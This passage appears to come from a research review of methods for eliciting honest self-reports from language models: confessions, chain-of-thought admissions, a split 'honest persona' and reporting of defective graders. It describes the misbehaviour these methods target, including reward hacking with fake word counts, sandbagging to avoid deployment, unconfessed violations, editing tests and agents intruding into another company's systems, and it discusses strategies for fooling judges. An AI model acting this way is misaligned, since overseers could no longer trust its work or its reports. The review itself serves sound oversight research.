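The basic control is to have a different model write the report from the same visible information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a version of this control and found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage could come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which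 similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage. The paper proposes checking inside the network whether the decision and the report share computations.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of separate scoring on a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession that lists every explicit or implied instruction, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes uncertainties and hard judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores only the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Scoring the confession doesn't require knowing whether the answer really complied. OpenAI reasons that a model can support a true account with evidence more easily than it can invent a false one that scores well.

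In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to count all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model broke instructions in 20% of answers, and about 7% if it did so in 60%.

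OpenAI also trained the model with a judge that was easy to fool. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the number was wrong. The judge became worse at catching failures in the letters, but the confessions grew more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure. Because the same weak judge scored both, the result is good evidence that an admission can be easier to check than the work.

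It is less clear what those confessions were based on. While working on the letter, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it would have to approximate the word counts. Its confession instead relied on the letter's text, saying that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. Another model might have written the same confession by counting the words, without seeing the chain of thought.

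Barak and colleagues think that a model's access to its own activations may help it confess. They hope to test this by comparing the model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. Equal accuracy would suggest that the activations add little. A stricter control would use pairs of transcripts that look the same but have different causes, because a model that only read the transcripts could not tell them apart.

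One existing test that comes close to this checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. Confession training improved reports on most tests but apparently made them worse on this one. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to avoid the threatened consequence. The transcript shows the wrong answers but may not show the motive.

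A reader of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues found this worrying, because earlier experiments had confirmed that the threat changes models' behaviour. The researchers agreed that confessions currently reveal a model's actions better than its motives. They said that the motive is hard to establish without running the same prompt with the threat removed, and that they would study the problem before deploying the method.

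Another objection is that a capable model could learn to write what a human checker would conclude from the easily visible signs. Its reports would then be accurate about obvious hacks but wrong about subtle ones. In one commenter's example, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some tampering but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it. A report that mentions only trivial faults then succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for a full confession.

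Barak and colleagues answer that a model can rarely be certain what will go undetected, so admitting the hack is the safer choice. They are also exploring heavy penalties for omissions and judges that get more computing time than the model. By the commenter's figures, the penalty for a discovered omission would have to exceed 50 times the loss from a misunderstood explanation, so a stronger judge looks more promising than a heavier penalty.

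### Admissions in the chain of thought

A model can also learn to make the admission while it is still working. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions. The researchers added cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.

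The researchers looked for questions on which a cue changed Llama's answer without Llama mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the reasoning Llama had written without the cue, so that it acknowledged the cue's influence and ended in the cued answer. The researchers trained Llama to imitate the edited reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately misspecified reward. This reward favoured the wrong answer whenever a cue was present, and 90% of the questions contained one.

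The researchers used seven kinds of cue. The table gives averages for the five they left out of the imitation stage. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to ignore cues.

| Preparation | Influenced answers that admitted it, before reinforcement learning | The same, after reinforcement learning | Unadmitted hacks, after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
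| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit their influence | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of answers that follow the cue multiplied by the share of those answers that don't admit it. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cue at least 99% of the time, so the preparation changed what they admitted, not how often they hacked. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on whether the model admitted following the cue. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model already trained to discuss cues learns the hack more easily by reasoning about it openly.

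The model's admissions became less informative during reinforcement learning. Earlier ones usually named both the cued answer and the answer the model's own analysis supported, which amounts to reporting a conflict. Later ones mostly resembled "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." A monitor can still use such a sentence, but it doesn't indicate that the hint is wrong.

By the end of training, the model mentioned cues almost every time. This was accurate, because cues by then determined every answer, but a model that had only memorised a remark about hints would have scored just as well. Earlier checkpoints give better evidence because they followed the cues only some of the time. Turpin and colleagues averaged how often a model reported a real influence and how often it reported none when there was none. This average peaked at 77%, compared with 50% for a model that always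 reports an influence, so the reports had some connection with what changed the answer.

That connection could still arise without privileged access. The admission comes before the answer, so writing that a professor favours A may push Llama towards A. Researchers could test this by deleting the admission and letting Llama finish its response. They could also ask another model to predict, from the question and cue alone, when Llama will follow the cue. If those predictions were as accurate as Llama's admissions, the admissions would not be evidence of privileged access.

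The method also worked, though less well, on cues that the reward had not directly reinforced, with 15% unadmitted hacks compared with 63% for the unprepared model. Turpin and colleagues caution that all their cues are fairly similar. *Would this change your answer?* supports this caution by citing a different method that gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. On harder tasks, encouraging a model to discuss hacks might also lead it to find hacks it would otherwise have missed.

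### A second persona as reviewer

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, separate the reporter from the model that answers. They add a small set of weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model answers. They then switch it on and insert a special marker and an instruction to review the answer. The model writes the review as an "honest persona" and ends it with PASS or FAIL. Training the adapter can't change the original answers, and the main model is not penalized when the persona exposes it.

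Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks for the training examples, each with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour. The second prompt might, for instance, tell the model not to upset a user who asks for feedback on an essay. The model under study answered each task under both prompts. Claude then compared the two answers and wrote the review that the persona should learn to give, using information that a reader of one answer would lack. This produced 28,321 examples across six models and 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

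Dietz and colleagues tested the method on the Llama version of the auditing model, using equal numbers of hacked and clean answers.

| Reviewer | Hacked answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona trained without hacking-related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
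| Honest persona limited to the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The model scored 0% without the adapter because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it to deny its hacks. The rise to 96.6% therefore largely measures how well the adapter overcomes that training. Ordinary Llama is a fairer baseline, and the persona's average is 24 points above it.

Even this comparison favours the persona, because it runs on a model that had read about the 52 errors, while ordinary Llama had not. The persona could recognise a country's population in brackets as an item on the list and infer a hack without knowing why the answer contained it. The clean answers came from ordinary Llama, so knowing the list might be enough to tell the two groups apart. Reviews often cite the invented study from the documents, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with a readout of the model's reasons.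 A better control would be a copy of Llama that had read the documents but had not been trained to exploit the errors. If it judged the same answers equally well, the persona's advantage would come from background knowledge.

In the more accurate versions, the adapter is on while the model rereads the conversation, so the persona works from new activations, not the ones behind the answer. If the persona reads out the model's actual reasons, limiting it to the original activations should help, but accuracy fell (last row of the table). Dietz and colleagues suggest that an active adapter can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour in the earlier text. Dietz's research report on *Split Personality Training* adds that an active adapter also gives the persona more computation to work with. Both explanations are plausible, so the drop doesn't rule out that the persona reads out the model's reasons,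 but the 96% result comes from a persona that processes the transcript again.

Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities in Gemma-3-12B. They swapped the system prompts, so that answers written under the biased prompt appeared under the neutral one and vice versa. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a persona trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on answers from Qwen3-14B. The second loss can't involve Gemma's reasons for the answers, because Gemma didn't write them. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning.

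They describe the estimate as approximate, and the two sets of answers may also differ in how much the system prompts reveal. Dietz's report concludes that the persona relies about equally on hidden knowledge and on superficial clues. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it divides only the 9.2 points lost in the swap, not the persona's whole accuracy.

A commenter on the report tested whether the unusual prompt alone could explain the confessions. The auditing model did not confess when given the same prompt without the adapter. The commenter also asked for a version that trains the model to answer an ordinary follow-up question, which would show whether a separate persona helps or any honesty training would work as well. Dietz agreed to run it, and expects the persona to matter most in a deceptive model, because whatever led the model to deceive would also affect its answer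 to a follow-up question but may not affect a character with different goals.

The persona was poor at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, and so have no hidden knowledge to report. Other skills carried over better, as the persona trained without hacking-related topics shows. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) similarly found in *Spilling the Beans* that training models to admit factual errors made them more likely to confess hidden objectives, even when pressed in the prompt to conceal them.

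### Reporting the grader

An agent can also report a faulty grader instead of exploiting it. It doesn't need privileged access to do this, because the fault is in the tests, which it can examine. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests, some of which rejected valid solutions. Some runs included a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, a written policy against editing tests and hardcoding answers, or both. Gomez did not retrain the models.

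| Provided to the agent | Runs with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Agents that filed a report almost never also hacked. Gomez had a separate record of each defect, and 99.4% of the reports identified a real one. These agents had therefore detected that passing the tests was not the same as solving the problem. The reporting tool may have prompted them to look for a fault, so the result doesn't show how often they would notice one unprompted. Nine problems are also too few to show how widely the effect applies. When agents had both the tool and the policy, two Gemini models did all the remaining hacking.

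After its agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test, OpenAI proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. This would reward honest reports when agents are most tempted to hack. It would require a grader that can tell broken tasks from difficult ones, since an agent could otherwise earn the reward by calling every hard task broken.
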